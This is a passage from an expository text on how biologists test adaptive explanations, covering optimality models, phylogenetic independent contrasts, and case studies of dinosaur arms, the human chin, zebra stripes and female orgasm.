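Foraging theory, which uses optimality models to predict what animals eat and how long they search in one place, attracted the fiercest criticism of this kind. In *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time* (1987), G. J. Pierce and J. G. Ollason argued, among other things, that there is no good reason to expect selection to make animals optimal, and no way to test whether it has. Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel replied in *Evolutionary insights should not be wasted*. Maynard Smith, writing with Parker in 1990, repeated his earlier answer that biologists who use such a model are not trying to prove that organisms are optimal.

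Pierce and Ollason were right that no single result can show that animals do not optimise anything. But a model with a definite currency can fail, and competing currencies can make different predictions. Honeybees often return to the hive with less nectar than they can carry. Schmid-Hempel, Alejandro Kacelnik and Houston showed in 1985 that this is hard to explain if bees maximise the energy they deliver per minute, but makes sense if they maximise the energy they gain per unit they use, because flying with a heavy load takes more energy. The second currency could still have fitted by coincidence, but later experiments showed that bees forced to carry extra weight die sooner, which gives an independent reason to think that a worker should limit its effort.

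Tests of optimal foraging theory show that it cannot accommodate every result. In 2001, Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed 134 studies of diet choice and found that the theory generally worked well for animals whose food stays still, such as seeds or nectar, but often failed for animals that hunt moving prey. A hunter's diet depends heavily on which prey escape, as well as on which prey it prefers.

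The dung flies show how new data can limit the choice of currency. Suppose a biologist suggests that the flies stop at 36 minutes instead of 41 because mating is dangerous. If the danger is equivalent to losing 0.22 per cent of a female's eggs for every minute of mating, the illustrative curve above makes 36 minutes the best time. The model now fits perfectly, but only because the biologist chose that figure to make it fit. The biologist should then keep the figure the same and predict what will happen where females are scarce, so that searching and guarding take 300 minutes. The original model predicts matings of 49 minutes there and the amended one predicts 41, and either could be wrong. Measuring how often predators catch mating flies would be another good test.

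### Adding a constraint after a misfit

Besides changing the currency, a biologist can rescue a model by deciding that the animal could not do what the model predicts. Greeff and Kjellberg discuss 11 possible reasons why fig wasps produce fewer sons than predicted, and dismiss only four as unlikely. For example, a mother may not notice another female who arrives later, or researchers may have mistaken two species in one fig for a single species. With so many explanations available, a biologist can nearly always find one that saves the model.

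Some of these explanations are easy to check. Hamilton's theory predicts the sex ratio among eggs, but researchers usually count adults. If more males than females die before emerging, the counts could be misleading even if the theory is right. In *Ceratosolen fusciceps*, one study found that about 23 per cent of male larvae died, compared with less than 7 per cent of females. At those rates, if 21.4 per cent of the eggs were male, about 18 per cent of the adults would be, which would explain the shortage of sons in this species. But in a related wasp, *C. arabicus*, more females die, so the shortage of sons would be even greater among the eggs than among the adults.

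Wild *Nasonia* females did not respond to the number of mothers in a patch, which led to another explanation of this kind, that they lack this information. This was a reasonable change to the model because separate laboratory experiments had already shown that females respond more to eggs in the pupa than to the presence of other females. The change would be progressive in Lakatos's sense if, for example, it correctly predicted how a female behaves when an experimenter removes the other eggs.

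Even a well-supported constraint changes what the model explains. The amended model may show that a wasp does as well as possible with the information it has, but the model doesn't explain why the wasp has so little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists still disagree about whether a constraint is part of an adaptive explanation or a rival to it. When a model fits only after a biologist adds a constraint, it seems fair to credit both selection and the constraint.

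### Comparing selection with selection plus something else

In 1994, Orzack and Sober proposed a procedure for deciding how much selection explains. They distinguished three claims about a trait. The weakest is that selection played some role in its evolution, and a stronger one is that selection was an important cause. The strongest is that selection is sufficient to explain the trait and that the trait is locally optimal, meaning better than any alternative open to the organism without a major redesign. They defined adaptationism as the view that this strongest claim is true of most nonmolecular traits.

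To test adaptationism for one trait, a biologist compares two models. The "censored" model includes only selection, while the "uncensored" one adds other influences, such as drift or the way genes determine the trait. Selection is a sufficient explanation if the censored model predicts the trait accurately, individuals don't differ in how well they fit the model, and the uncensored model fails on one of these points. Orzack and Sober wanted biologists to count the results of such tests. Sober compares adaptationism to phrenology, the attempt to read character from skull shape, which scientists abandoned after its explanations kept failing. On this view, adaptationism can fail only after many optimality models have failed, though any one of those models can fail immediately.

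The requirement about individuals prevents a model from passing the test because of a misleading average. If a model predicts that a bird's wings should be 6.4 inches long, a population in which half the birds have 5.4-inch wings and half have 7.4-inch wings matches the prediction on average, although no bird does. Orzack and Sober searched the literature and found only four analyses that measured both the accuracy of the predictions and the differences between individuals. Two were about nesting in digger wasps and two about sex ratios in *Nasonia*. Zhang's objection that nobody knows how to draw a fair sample of traits would still apply to a larger collection of analyses.

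Selection itself sometimes keeps individuals different. Sober describes a game in which animals compete for a prize worth 50 points. "Hawks" fight, and a hawk that is injured loses 100 points. "Doves" only display, and when two doves meet, each loses 10 points in wasted time. A hawk averages −25 points against another hawk and gets 50 against a dove. A dove gets nothing against a hawk and averages 15 against another dove. Whichever type is rare does better, and the two do equally well when seven-twelfths of the animals are hawks. This model predicts a mixture, so finding both types in a population would not be evidence against it, but would be evidence against a model that predicts the same behaviour from everyone, as Hamilton's does for mothers in the same situation.

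Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected in 1996 that Orzack and Sober had combined two separate questions: whether selection is the only important cause of a trait, and whether the trait is optimal. Sober's own examples from genetics support this objection. In one, animals with two copies of gene A have a fitness of 1.1, those with two copies of gene a have 1.0, and those with one of each have 0.9. When A is rare, nearly every copy is in an animal with one of each, the least fit kind. Selection will therefore eliminate A if it starts at a frequency below one-third, even though a population with only A would be fitter. Selection alone produces this suboptimal outcome, so someone who tested the importance of selection with an optimality model would wrongly conclude that selection was not enough to explain it. Sickle-cell haemoglobin is a real case in which selection has a less than ideal result.

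Brandon and Rausher also disagreed with how Orzack and Sober compared the accuracy of the two models, and Godfrey-Smith noticed a related difficulty. The uncensored model is usually more complicated. If the censored model is the uncensored one with the other influences set to zero, the uncensored model can never fit the same data worse, because its author can always set them to zero too. It will usually fit slightly better by matching chance variation in the data, which statisticians call overfitting. An uncensored model with several adjustable numbers could therefore appear to show that drift or development mattered when neither did.

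Statisticians deal with this by testing both models on new data or by penalising the more complicated one. Under Akaike's rule, which is commonly used, each adjustable number is worth including only if it raises the natural logarithm of the likelihood by more than 1. If two extra numbers for drift raise it by only 1.5 in total, the model with selection alone scores better.

Models with only selection can overfit as well. In the hawk–dove game, a biologist who has not measured the costs of injury and display can adjust them until the predicted mixture matches the population. If 11 out of 12 animals are hawks, reducing the cost of injury will make the model fit. Parker's model is less open to this criticism because he measured the value of longer matings and the time spent searching and guarding, rather than adjusting them to fit how long the flies mate.

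## What comparison across species can show

Many adaptive explanations predict a pattern across species. If long tails help animals keep their balance in trees, tree-dwelling species should tend to have longer tails than their ground-dwelling relatives. Traub found such a pattern in the bristles of fleas, and it was persuasive because unrelated fleas had evolved similar bristles.

Suppose that 20 tree-dwelling species have long tails and 20 ground-dwelling species have short ones. This is weak evidence that long tails are useful in trees if all the tree-dwellers inherited both the tail and the habit from one ancestor. The two then came together only once, which may have been a coincidence, and the number of species descended from that ancestor doesn't make coincidence any less likely.

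### Why related species are not separate cases

Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, asked readers to imagine two species that differ in brain weight and body weight. Each gives rise to 100 new species almost identical to itself. A biologist who picks 50 of these at random and plots brain weight against body weight will probably find a highly significant correlation. But the 50 species contain little more information than the original two, and a straight line can always be drawn through two points.

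Felsenstein also presented a simulation of 40 species in two groups of 20, in which two traits evolved independently of each other. An ordinary statistical test showed a significant relationship between the traits across all 40 species, although there was none within either group. He calculated that the 40 species provided only about as much information as three independent observations.

His solution was to analyse differences between relatives. The difference between two sister species depends only on what has happened since they separated, so it is independent of the difference between another pair. He assumed that traits evolve by Brownian motion, a random walk in which the variance of the change is proportional to the length of the branch. The method then has four steps:

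1. Take two species that are each other's closest relatives on the tree, and subtract one from the other for each trait. The result is called a contrast.
2. Divide the contrast by the square root of the total length of the two branches, since species that have been apart for longer have had more time to diverge.
3. Replace the two species with an estimate of their common ancestor, which is their average, weighted towards the species on the shorter branch.
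4. If the two branches have lengths v₁ and v₂, lengthen the branch leading to the ancestor by v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂), because the ancestor's value is only an estimate.

Repeating these steps until one ancestor remains turns n species into n − 1 independent contrasts. Garland, Harvey and Ives (1992) point out in *Procedures for the Analysis of Comparative Data Using Phylogenetically Independent Contrasts* that the method does not require a tree that splits in two at every fork.

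### Four species and three contrasts

Take four species, with A and B as closest relatives and C and D as closest relatives. Every branch has length 1.

| Species | Trait X | Trait Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 9 |

The ordinary correlation between X and Y is 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. If the traits were unrelated and the species independent, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 3 per cent of the time (p = 0.03). Researchers usually call a result significant if this figure is below 5 per cent.

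The estimated value of both traits is 1.5 in the ancestor of A and B and 9.5 in the ancestor of C and D. The contrast calculation lengthens the branches leading to these ancestors from 1 to 1.5, which gives the oldest contrast a variance of 3.

| Contrast | Difference in X | Difference in Y | Variance | Standardised X | Standardised Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −1 | 1 | 2 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
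| C minus D | −1 | 1 | 2 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ancestor of A and B minus ancestor of C and D | −8 | −8 | 3 | −4.62 | −4.62 |

Subtracting B from A is no more correct than subtracting A from B, so the correlation has to be calculated through the origin, without first subtracting an average:

r = (−0.5 − 0.5 + 21.33) / (0.5 + 0.5 + 21.33) = 0.91.

With three contrasts, p is about 0.09, so the result is no longer significant. In both pairs of close relatives, the species with more of X has less of Y, so all the evidence that X and Y increase together comes from one ancient split.

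A biologist who does not trust the deeper branches of an evolutionary tree can limit the comparison to pairs of close relatives, such as two seals, two bats and two deer. Felsenstein credited this idea to a student he could not identify. The method discards at least half the data, and a simple count of the directions in which the pairs differ cannot reach statistical significance with fewer than six pairs, even if all differ in the same direction.

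### Traits that arose once

Felsenstein's method gives an ancient split less weight, but one large change can still produce a significant result. If C and D had scored ten points higher for both traits, the correlation between the contrasts would be 0.98 (p = 0.02), even though the traits would still have increased together only once and both close pairs would still contradict the pattern.

In *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018) simulated two unrelated traits evolving in two groups of species, with a single burst of change in the ancestor of one group. The larger the burst, the more often independent contrasts gave a significant correlation between the traits. Such a burst violates the method's assumption of Brownian motion, and biologists can look for it by checking whether one contrast is far larger than the rest.

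Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn described the same problem in 2015 for traits that a species either has or lacks. All mammals, and only mammals, produce milk and have three bones in the middle ear. Nobody thinks this is good evidence that milk and ear bones are connected, and Darwin had warned against such inferences. Yet a widely used test devised by Mark Pagel yields a strong association.

Uyeda and colleagues showed why two traits that each arose only once can appear strongly linked. Suppose that both arose on the same branch, of length t, in a tree whose branches have a total length of T. If the traits evolved independently, the probability that both arose on that branch is (t/T)². If they always change together, it is t/T. The data are therefore T/t times as probable if the traits are linked than if they evolved independently. When the branch makes up a fiftieth of the tree, the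 ratio is 50 to 1. Adding species until the total branch length doubles also doubles the ratio, even if neither trait changes in any of the added species.

This reasoning would be sound if the biologist had chosen the two traits without knowing where they arose, because finding both on the same short branch would then be surprising. But biologists often choose to study traits that distinguish a group. Mammals have many such traits, and any two of them will have arisen on the same branch.

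Boyko and Beaulieu (2022), in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, repeated Maddison and FitzJohn's simulations and got the same false correlations, which they attribute to the choice of models. Pagel's test compares a model in which the traits are linked with one in which they are independent and evolve at the same rates across the whole tree. If one group evolves unusually for some unrecorded reason, the linked model fits better because only it lets the rates differ. When Boyko and Beaulieu added a model in which the traits are independent but their rates can vary across the tree, support for a link fell drastically.

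Even a fairer null model can't make up for a lack of repeated cases. If milk and the middle-ear bones of mammals each arose once, on the same branch of the evolutionary tree, the tree can't show whether one led to the other.

### Models with an optimum

Brownian motion is a strange model of adaptation, because a trait that follows it can wander any distance from where it began. Selection should often keep a trait near the value that works best. In 1997 Thomas Hansen introduced models that include such a pull. In a short time dt, a trait x changes by

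dx = α(θ − x)dt + σdB,

where θ is the optimum, α is the strength of the pull towards it, and σdB is a random change like that in Brownian motion. If the optimum shifts, the average distance from it shrinks by half every (ln 2)/α units of time. With a half-life of one million years, a species that starts 8 centimetres from its new optimum will on average be 1 centimetre away after three million years.

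A strong pull toward an optimum soon erases the effects of ancestry on a trait. Felsenstein noted that related species cause no statistical problem if their traits respond almost instantly to present conditions, but biologists usually need the evolutionary tree to find out whether they do.

Biologists can test an adaptive explanation by modelling a trait as evolving toward different optimal values in species with different ways of life, then checking how well the model fits the data. In 2009 Scales and colleagues did this for the proportion of fast-contracting fibres in the muscles of 22 lizard species. A model based on how the lizards escape predators fitted far better than one based on how they find food.

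Uyeda and colleagues suspected that much of this success came from the horned lizards, which often specialise in eating ants and can squirt blood from their eyes. The escape model was the simplest one in which these lizards had their own optimum, and many things about them could explain unusual muscles. When Uyeda and colleagues let a computer also place shifts anywhere on the tree, the escape model still had some support, but part of the original evidence came from one change in the ancestor of the horned lizards.

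Small trees make these models especially unreliable. Natalie Cooper and colleagues warned in 2016 that standard tests often select a model with an optimum when the trait evolved by Brownian motion, and that many published studies used few enough species to have this problem. Small measurement errors make it worse because they make close relatives look less alike, as a strong pull towards an optimum also would. In the four-species example, a model with optima near 1.5 and 9.5 would fit trait X very well, but it would have four adjustable numbers (two optima, a strength of pull and a rate of random change) for four observations.

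Cooper and colleagues recommended simulating data from the fitted models and comparing them with the real data. Even when a result is reliable, the trait may stay near one value for reasons other than selection. For example, if development rarely produces very long or very short legs, leg length will also seem to have an optimum.

### What a correlation leaves open

Armand Leroi, Michael Rose and George Lauder objected in 1994 that a correlation does not identify its cause, even if it has evolved many times. Selection may have favoured the trait being studied, or another trait that shares some of its genes. They argued that biologists also need to know how the traits are inherited and how selection acts on them.

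Felsenstein gives an example in which the traits do not share genes. Cold weather might favour large, dark animals, while warm weather favours small, pale ones. Size and colour would then change together in one lineage after another. A biologist who knew nothing about the weather might conclude that dark colours are useful to large animals, and independent contrasts would not correct the mistake.

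Hudson Reeve and Paul Sherman defended a way of studying adaptation that depends less on history. In 1993 they had proposed defining an adaptation as the variant, among a stated set, that has the highest fitness in a given environment. To find out why dark animals remain common, a biologist would compare how well dark and pale ones survive and reproduce now. Reeve and Sherman also argued that explaining a trait by shared ancestry does not rule out selection. If twenty species all kept their ancestor's dark colour because selection removed pale animals in each of them, counting the species as a single case would discard evidence of selection.

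This is a good answer to why a trait persists, but not to why it first spread. If dark animals are also larger than pale ones, comparing them may not identify the cause of the advantage either. To separate the two effects, a biologist could change an animal's colour without changing its size. Biologists studying zebra stripes have similarly combined comparisons with experiments.

### Which came first

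The order in which traits evolved can rule out some explanations of their origin. If a trait existed before a particular use, that use cannot be why it arose. Finding that a trait appeared after a need for it is weaker evidence, because the trait may still have spread for another reason. If the trait and its use appear on the same branch of the evolutionary tree, the tree doesn't show which came first.

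In Gould and Vrba's account, feathers first evolved for warmth, larger ones on the arms then helped a running animal catch insects, and these later turned out to be useful for flight. A wing feather can therefore have some older features that are exaptations for flight and some newer ones that are adaptations for it.

The feathered dinosaurs that could not fly include *Yutyrannus*, an early relative of *Tyrannosaurus* that had simple, hair-like feathers and weighed over a tonne. Mead, Funston and Brusatte (2025), in *Forelimb reduction and digit loss were evolutionarily decoupled in oviraptorosaurian theropod dinosaurs*, note that some of the earliest known feathers with a central quill and vanes belonged to oviraptorosaurs, a group of dinosaurs with parrot-like skulls. One oviraptorosaur, *Caudipteryx*, had short arms. Birds also needed small bodies and long arms to fly, and according to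 *Assesment and interpretation of negative forelimb allometry*, dinosaurs had begun to evolve both long before birds flew.

The conclusion about quills and vanes depends on where oviraptorosaurs belong on the evolutionary tree. A few palaeontologists have argued that oviraptorosaurs' ancestors could fly, in which case such feathers might have begun as an adaptation for flight. The simpler feathers of more distant relatives would still be older than flight.

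### The arms of *Tyrannosaurus*

Gould and Lewontin suggested that the arms of *Tyrannosaurus* shrank as a side effect of growth that favoured a larger head and hind legs. Mead and colleagues report that later studies found that larger species tended to have proportionally smaller arms throughout the theropods, the group of two-legged dinosaurs that includes *Tyrannosaurus*.

However, body size does not explain the pattern very well. Scherer, Steell and Upchurch collected data on 85 species for *Drivers and mechanisms of convergent forelimb reduction in non-avian theropod dinosaurs* (2026) and, where they could, divided skull length by arm length. *Tyrannosaurus* weighed about 8.5 tonnes and had a ratio of 1.62, while *Majungasaurus* weighed only 1.6 tonnes and had a ratio of 1.61. The giant fish-eaters *Baryonyx* and *Suchomimus* had ratios of about 0.75.

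Scherer and colleagues counted at least five groups in which arms no longer than the skull evolved separately, three of which clearly met a stricter standard too, so the evidence does not depend on a single ancient event. They also scored the strength of each skull from its shape, teeth, bite force and how firmly its bones were joined. Allowing for ancestry, this score predicted short arms better than body mass did. After they corrected both measures for body mass, skull strength accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in the ratio of arm length to skull length.

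Scherer and colleagues think that these predators came to rely on their jaws as their prey grew larger, and that once the arms lost their role in hunting, selection reduced them because smaller arms use less energy. In their view selection acted on the arms themselves, whereas Gould and Lewontin thought the arms shrank because of selection on other parts of the body. Under both accounts, species with powerful heads should have short arms, so the correlation is not evidence for one over the other.

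The order of the changes might help show whether small arms were a direct side effect of growing a larger head, because the two should then have changed together. Scherer and colleagues estimated the traits of extinct ancestors and found that skulls became strong and bodies large before the arms became short. But this order depends partly on the thresholds they chose for a strong skull and a short arm, and they accept that changes in the arms may also have influenced the skull.

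Arms also shrank in different ways in different groups. In *Majungasaurus* and its relatives the hand shrank first, and in another group the forearm did, so one shared growth mechanism is unlikely to explain them all. The parts of tyrannosaur arms shrank roughly together, which is compatible with Gould and Lewontin's suggestion about that group. The skull-to-arm ratio also rises if the skull gets longer, even if the arm does not change. *Tyrannosaurus* had a longer upper arm bone than any other member of its wider group in the study.

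### The human chin

Gould and Lewontin's other anatomical example, the chin, is harder to study by comparison because humans are the only living primates that have one. Von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Is the human chin a spandrel?*, made this easier by measuring parts of the jaw that all apes share. They took 46 measurements, nine of them from the region that forms the chin, on the skulls and jaws of 532 humans and other apes.

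The first question was whether drift could have produced the differences between humans and the last ancestor they shared with chimpanzees. The test multiplies a measure of the total change by the population size, because drift is slower in larger populations, and divides it by the number of generations. Drift alone should give about 46, the number of skull and jaw measurements. The human branch gave about 120, and still gave 94 with a smaller assumed population, so the skull and jaw as a whole had changed too fast for drift.

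The next step was to separate selection on a part from changes that it underwent because of selection on other parts. Suppose the length and height of a jaw each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, which means that longer jaws are usually taller. If β is the strength of selection on each measurement, with the other held constant, the changes are:

- change in length = β(length) + 0.8β(height)
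- change in height = 0.8β(length) + β(height).

If selection acts on length with a strength of −1 and does not act on height, length falls by 1 and height falls by 0.8 as a by-product. If selection also favours taller jaws with a strength of 0.5, height still falls by 0.3, because the 0.8 lost through selection on length exceeds the 0.5 gained through selection on height. Von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues solved equations of this kind in reverse, using the changes and covariances to estimate the selection on each measurement.

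Three of the nine chin measurements had changed in the direction that selection favoured, three showed no significant selection, and three had changed against the direction of selection. Von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues concluded that the chin is largely a by-product of smaller front teeth and of changes in the skull associated with walking upright. Two of the three directly selected changes were a shorter tooth-bearing part of the jaw and a lower front to the jaw. This fits Gould and Lewontin's idea that the chin sticks out because the upper part of the jaw shrank more than the lower.

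In the University at Buffalo's *Keep your chin up* (2026), von Cramon-Taubadel says that the chin "evolved largely by accident and not through direct selection". "Accident" here means a side effect of selection on other parts, not drift, which the study rejected for the skull and jaw as a whole.

The study is much better evidence than the chin's apparent lack of a use, but it does not settle the question. The nine measurements describe the front of the jaw but do not include the chin's most forward point. A measurement that changed against the direction of selection was also still under selection, as with jaw height. The researchers included no fossils, so they had to estimate the common ancestor from living apes and treat all of human evolution since then as one branch. Smaller front teeth and upright walking began early on that branch, while the distinctive chin appeared late. Selection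 for the chin late on the branch could be hard to detect in the total change.

Some adaptive explanations of the chin also have problems. A chin reduces some of the strain on the front of the jaw, but it does not protect against the sideways bending that chewing causes in some monkeys. Von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues found little support for the idea that chins attract mates. They think smaller teeth began the chin's development, and the muscles used in speech may later have added to it.

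Coquerelle, Prados-Frutos and colleagues (2013) offer another, rival explanation of the chin as a by-product in *Short Faces, Big Tongues*. They propose that the human face became shorter while the tongue stayed relatively large, and that the jaw changed shape to leave room for breathing and swallowing. They add that several extinct human relatives had some form of bony projection at the front of the jaw. If these projections evolved separately, biologists could check whether they appeared where the teeth had shrunk or where the face had shortened around a large tongue.

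## Testing rival explanations of a single trait

Biologists often have to choose between several explanations of a single trait, such as the human chin. Researchers studying zebra stripes, for example, have listed the rival explanations, worked out where their predictions differ and tested them in several ways.

### Where striped animals live

Galton, Wallace and Darwin argued about zebra stripes in the nineteenth century, and biologists have since suggested more than a dozen uses for them. *The function of zebra stripes* (Caro, Izzo and colleagues, 2014) sorted these uses into five groups and compared the seven wild species of the horse family. The three species of zebra have bold stripes, the African wild ass has thin stripes on its legs, and the three Asian species have none. If stripes evolved for a particular use, they should be boldest in animals that live where that use matters most.

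| Explanation | Where stripes should be boldest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage among trees | In woodland | No consistent link |
| Confusing or warning off predators | Where lions or hyenas live | A few links among the seven species, none among 20 subspecies |
| Cooling | In the hottest places | No link with maximum temperature |
| Recognising other zebras | In species that live in large groups | No link |
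| Avoiding biting flies | Where biting flies are active for longest | Links with most measures of striping |

Caro and colleagues scored photographs for stripes on each part of the body and measured how much each animal's range overlapped with predators, woodland and flies. In an analysis of the 20 subspecies that allowed for shared ancestry, horsefly activity predicted stripes on the face, neck, flanks, rump and legs. The range of tsetse flies, which also feed on blood, predicted stripes on the belly.

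Bold stripes evolved only once in the horse family, so the difference between zebras and unstriped species counts as a single case. Every zebra species shares more of its range with tsetse flies than any unstriped species does, but it also shares more of its range with lions. Differences in striping among subspecies are therefore better evidence.

The measure of horseflies was also indirect. Nobody has mapped where horseflies live, so the researchers counted the consecutive months in which temperature and humidity would suit them. They made 12 versions of this measure, from one month to 12, and for each part of the body used the version that fitted best. They used only one measure each for woodland and lions. If 12 independent measures were unrelated to stripes, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one passed the usual 5 per cent significance test. These 12 overlap heavily, so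 the chance of a false positive was lower. But most of the reported p-values for horseflies lay between 0.01 and 0.05, so they are weaker evidence than they appear.

A climate-based measure of flies may also reflect other effects of climate. In *How the zebra got its stripes* (2015), Brenda Larison and colleagues compared plains zebras across Africa and found that temperature best predicted the animals' stripes. They thought this might support the cooling explanation. Caro and Theodore Stankowich replied in *Concordance on zebra stripes* that cooling does not easily explain striped legs, and that the African wild ass has striped legs and suffers badly from horseflies. In *Concordance on zebra stripes is not black and white* (2015), Larison, Harrigan and colleagues agreed that the two sets of results were largely compatible but disagreed about what they meant. Both explanations could fit the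 same geographic pattern, so testing them against each other required experiments.

### Striped horses and painted cows

For *Benefits of zebra stripes* (2019), Caro, Argueta and colleagues watched horseflies around three captive zebras and nine horses in Somerset, England. Flies landed on a horse about once a minute and on a zebra about once every four minutes. Something other than stripes could explain this difference, since the zebras also swished their tails more than twice as often as the horses and sometimes ran away from flies.

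The researchers therefore dressed seven horses in a black coat, a white coat and a striped coat, for 30 minutes each and in random order. Far fewer flies landed on the striped coat than on the plain ones. The horses' bare heads attracted similar numbers of flies whichever coat they wore, so the difference was not due to fewer flies being around when the horses wore stripes. The heads served as a control, which Barash's bluebird study had lacked. Because flies still came to the heads of horses in striped coats, stripes seem to work only at close range. Video of the live zebras supported this, showing that approaching flies failed to slow down in the last half-second and often bumped into the zebra.

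The experiment had some weaknesses. The coats were shop-bought and made of different fabrics, and the people counting flies knew what result to expect.

*Cows painted with zebra-like striping can avoid biting fly attack* (Kojima, Oishi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in Japan on six black cows. Each cow spent three days with white stripes, three with black stripes and three unpainted. The black stripes were hard to see, so they tested whether the smell of paint kept flies away. The researchers counted flies in photographs of each cow's right side and recorded movements that repel flies, such as stamping and flicking the tail.

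| Treatment | Average flies on legs | Average flies on body | Defensive movements in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpainted | 86.7 | 42.1 | 53.0 |
| Black stripes | 73.1 | 38.6 | 54.4 |
| White stripes | 40.2 | 15.3 | 39.8 |

Cows with white stripes had 57 per cent fewer flies than unpainted cows and half as many as cows with black stripes. They also made about 25 per cent fewer defensive movements than unpainted cows. In *Correction*, Kojima, Oishi and colleagues (2020) revised some of the averages for individual movements but not the fly counts.

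The white paint also made the cows paler, and biting flies tend to prefer dark surfaces. Kojima and colleagues did not paint any cow plain white or grey, so they could not tell how much of the effect came from the stripes. About 78 per cent of the flies they trapped nearby were stable flies, and only 0.5 per cent were horseflies, which belong to a different family. The experiment therefore did not repeat the test on horseflies, but it is evidence that black-and-white stripes deter stable flies too.

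### How stripes stop a fly from landing

Caro, Fogg and colleagues corrected several of these problems in *Why don't horseflies land on zebras?* (2023). They printed patterns of nearly equal average brightness on one kind of cotton and counted landings from video.

Ten horses wore coats with stripes of different contrast. Each increase of 0.01 in contrast, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced horsefly landings by about 1.2 per cent. At that rate, stripes with a contrast of 0.86, the closest to a zebra's, would receive about 65 per cent fewer landings than plain grey. This is good evidence that the pattern itself deters horseflies, since the coats were otherwise very similar.

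Checked patterns also deter horseflies. In a second experiment with 16 horses, the plain grey coat received 13 times as many landings as a regular checkerboard and four times as many as an irregular one. *Zebra stripes, tabanid biting flies and the aperture effect* had earlier reported that flies avoided both checks and stripes. This ruled out the idea that stripes deceive flies with the illusion seen on a barber's pole, because that illusion requires parallel lines. Caro and colleagues now think that horseflies look for large dark patches when they are close to an animal, and that thin, sharply contrasting stripes break up these patches.

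*Sunlit zebra stripes may confuse the thermal perception of blood vessels* proposes another mechanism, in which the different temperatures of black and white stripes hide the warmth of the blood vessels beneath. Ireland and Ruxton (2025), in *Zebra stripes*, object that horseflies cut the skin and drink the blood that pools there, so they do not need to find a particular vessel. Hiding the vessels also would not explain why flies fail to land.

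### What biting flies do not explain

Ireland and Ruxton accept that biting flies are the only explanation with direct evidence, but doubt that flies fully explain zebras' stripes. Antelopes live among the same flies but lack such stripes. Mountain and Grevy's zebras have bold stripes even though they live in drier or more mountainous places with fewer biting flies. Some zebras have few or no stripes on their bellies and legs, where many horseflies prefer to bite, yet zebras have striped manes, which flies cannot easily bite through. Checks deter flies as well as stripes do, so deterring flies also does not explain why zebras evolved stripes in particular.

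Most of the experiments with horseflies took place in Europe, where the flies do not normally meet zebras. In Kenya, stable flies preferred landing on impala skins to zebra skins. But when Caro drove around Tanzania with animal skins as lures, more tsetse flies landed on a zebra skin than on a wildebeest skin. The Tanzanian result is awkward for the fly explanation because the strongest link in the 2014 comparison was between tsetse flies and belly stripes.

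Caro and colleagues suggested that zebras need more protection from flies than antelopes do because zebras have short hair and flies carry diseases that can kill them. Ireland and Ruxton replied that several of these diseases kill domestic horses but are usually mild in zebras, and that zebras could have evolved longer hair if flies were such a danger. The experiments count fly landings, which matter to selection only if they affect how many offspring a zebra leaves. Researchers could make progress by measuring how much biting flies reduce the survival or reproduction of wild zebras compared with other grazers.

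The evidence against the other explanations varies in strength. Tests have failed to support the cooling explanation. Barrels covered in striped hides stayed no cooler than others, and researchers who filmed the air above zebra hides did not find the cooling currents that the explanation requires. The hides on the barrels were dry, though, so that experiment could not test whether stripes help sweat evaporate. Many biologists reject protection from lions because lions kill more zebras than expected from the number of zebras. But as Ireland and Ruxton point out, zebras are the size of prey that lions prefer. The explanation depends on whether lions would kill even more zebras if zebras had no stripes.

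Recent work on butterflies gives some reason to keep testing whether zebra stripes confuse predators. *越漂亮越难捉？* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes experiments in which people tried to catch virtual butterflies on a touchscreen. They aimed further behind butterflies with more misleading wing patterns. Most earlier studies of this effect used targets without moving wings or limbs, so they may have missed some of it. The butterfly result does not show that stripes confuse lions, but researchers could repeat the touchscreen test with running zebras.

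Ireland and Ruxton prefer their own explanation, that stripes help wildebeest and other grazers find zebras and form mixed herds, which are safer from lions. They checked five explanations against 18 features of zebras, such as the width of the stripes and the pattern on the tail. The biting-fly explanation fitted six of the features poorly, while their own fitted or possibly fitted all 18. But they admit that no direct evidence supports it. They knew about these features when they judged the fit, so the good score is mainly a reason to test the idea. One test they propose is whether grazers approach a striped dummy more readily than a plain one.

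### Female orgasm

The zebra researchers mostly compared one use with another, but the debate over the human female orgasm includes the possibility that the trait has no use. Women can conceive without orgasm, and in 1979 the anthropologist Donald Symons proposed that it is a by-product of selection on men. The penis and the clitoris develop from the same tissue in the embryo. In his account, selection favoured orgasm in men because it accompanies ejaculation, and women have it because they share men's early development. Men's nipples have a similar explanation, with the sexes reversed.

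Others have proposed that orgasm strengthens the bond between partners, encourages women to have sex, or helps them retain the sperm of particular men. In *The Case of the Female Orgasm* (2005), Lloyd examined 20 adaptive explanations and concluded that Symons's by-product explanation had better support than any of them. Many of the adaptive explanations assumed that women usually have orgasms during intercourse. The surveys she collected suggested that only about a quarter reliably do and about a third rarely or never do. If female orgasm is a by-product, selection never favoured it for reproduction, so it need not accompany intercourse.

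Lloyd also criticised the evidence for sperm retention. In 1993 the biologists Robin Baker and Mark Bellis reported that women retained more sperm when they had an orgasm at about the same time as their partner or soon afterwards. Lloyd pointed out that nearly three-quarters of the crucial samples came from one woman. Even a reliable difference would not have shown that retaining more sperm makes conception more likely. *An evolutionary behaviorist perspective on orgasm* also questions whether selection would produce something so complex mainly to move sperm, and proposes instead that orgasm encourages women to have sex again with genetically desirable men.

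Women often have intercourse without orgasm, but this is weak evidence that orgasm is a by-product, because the idea that it helps women choose between men predicts the same thing. If orgasm has that function, it should happen with some men and not others. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether orgasm depends on the man's qualities and whether it affects who fathers a woman's children.

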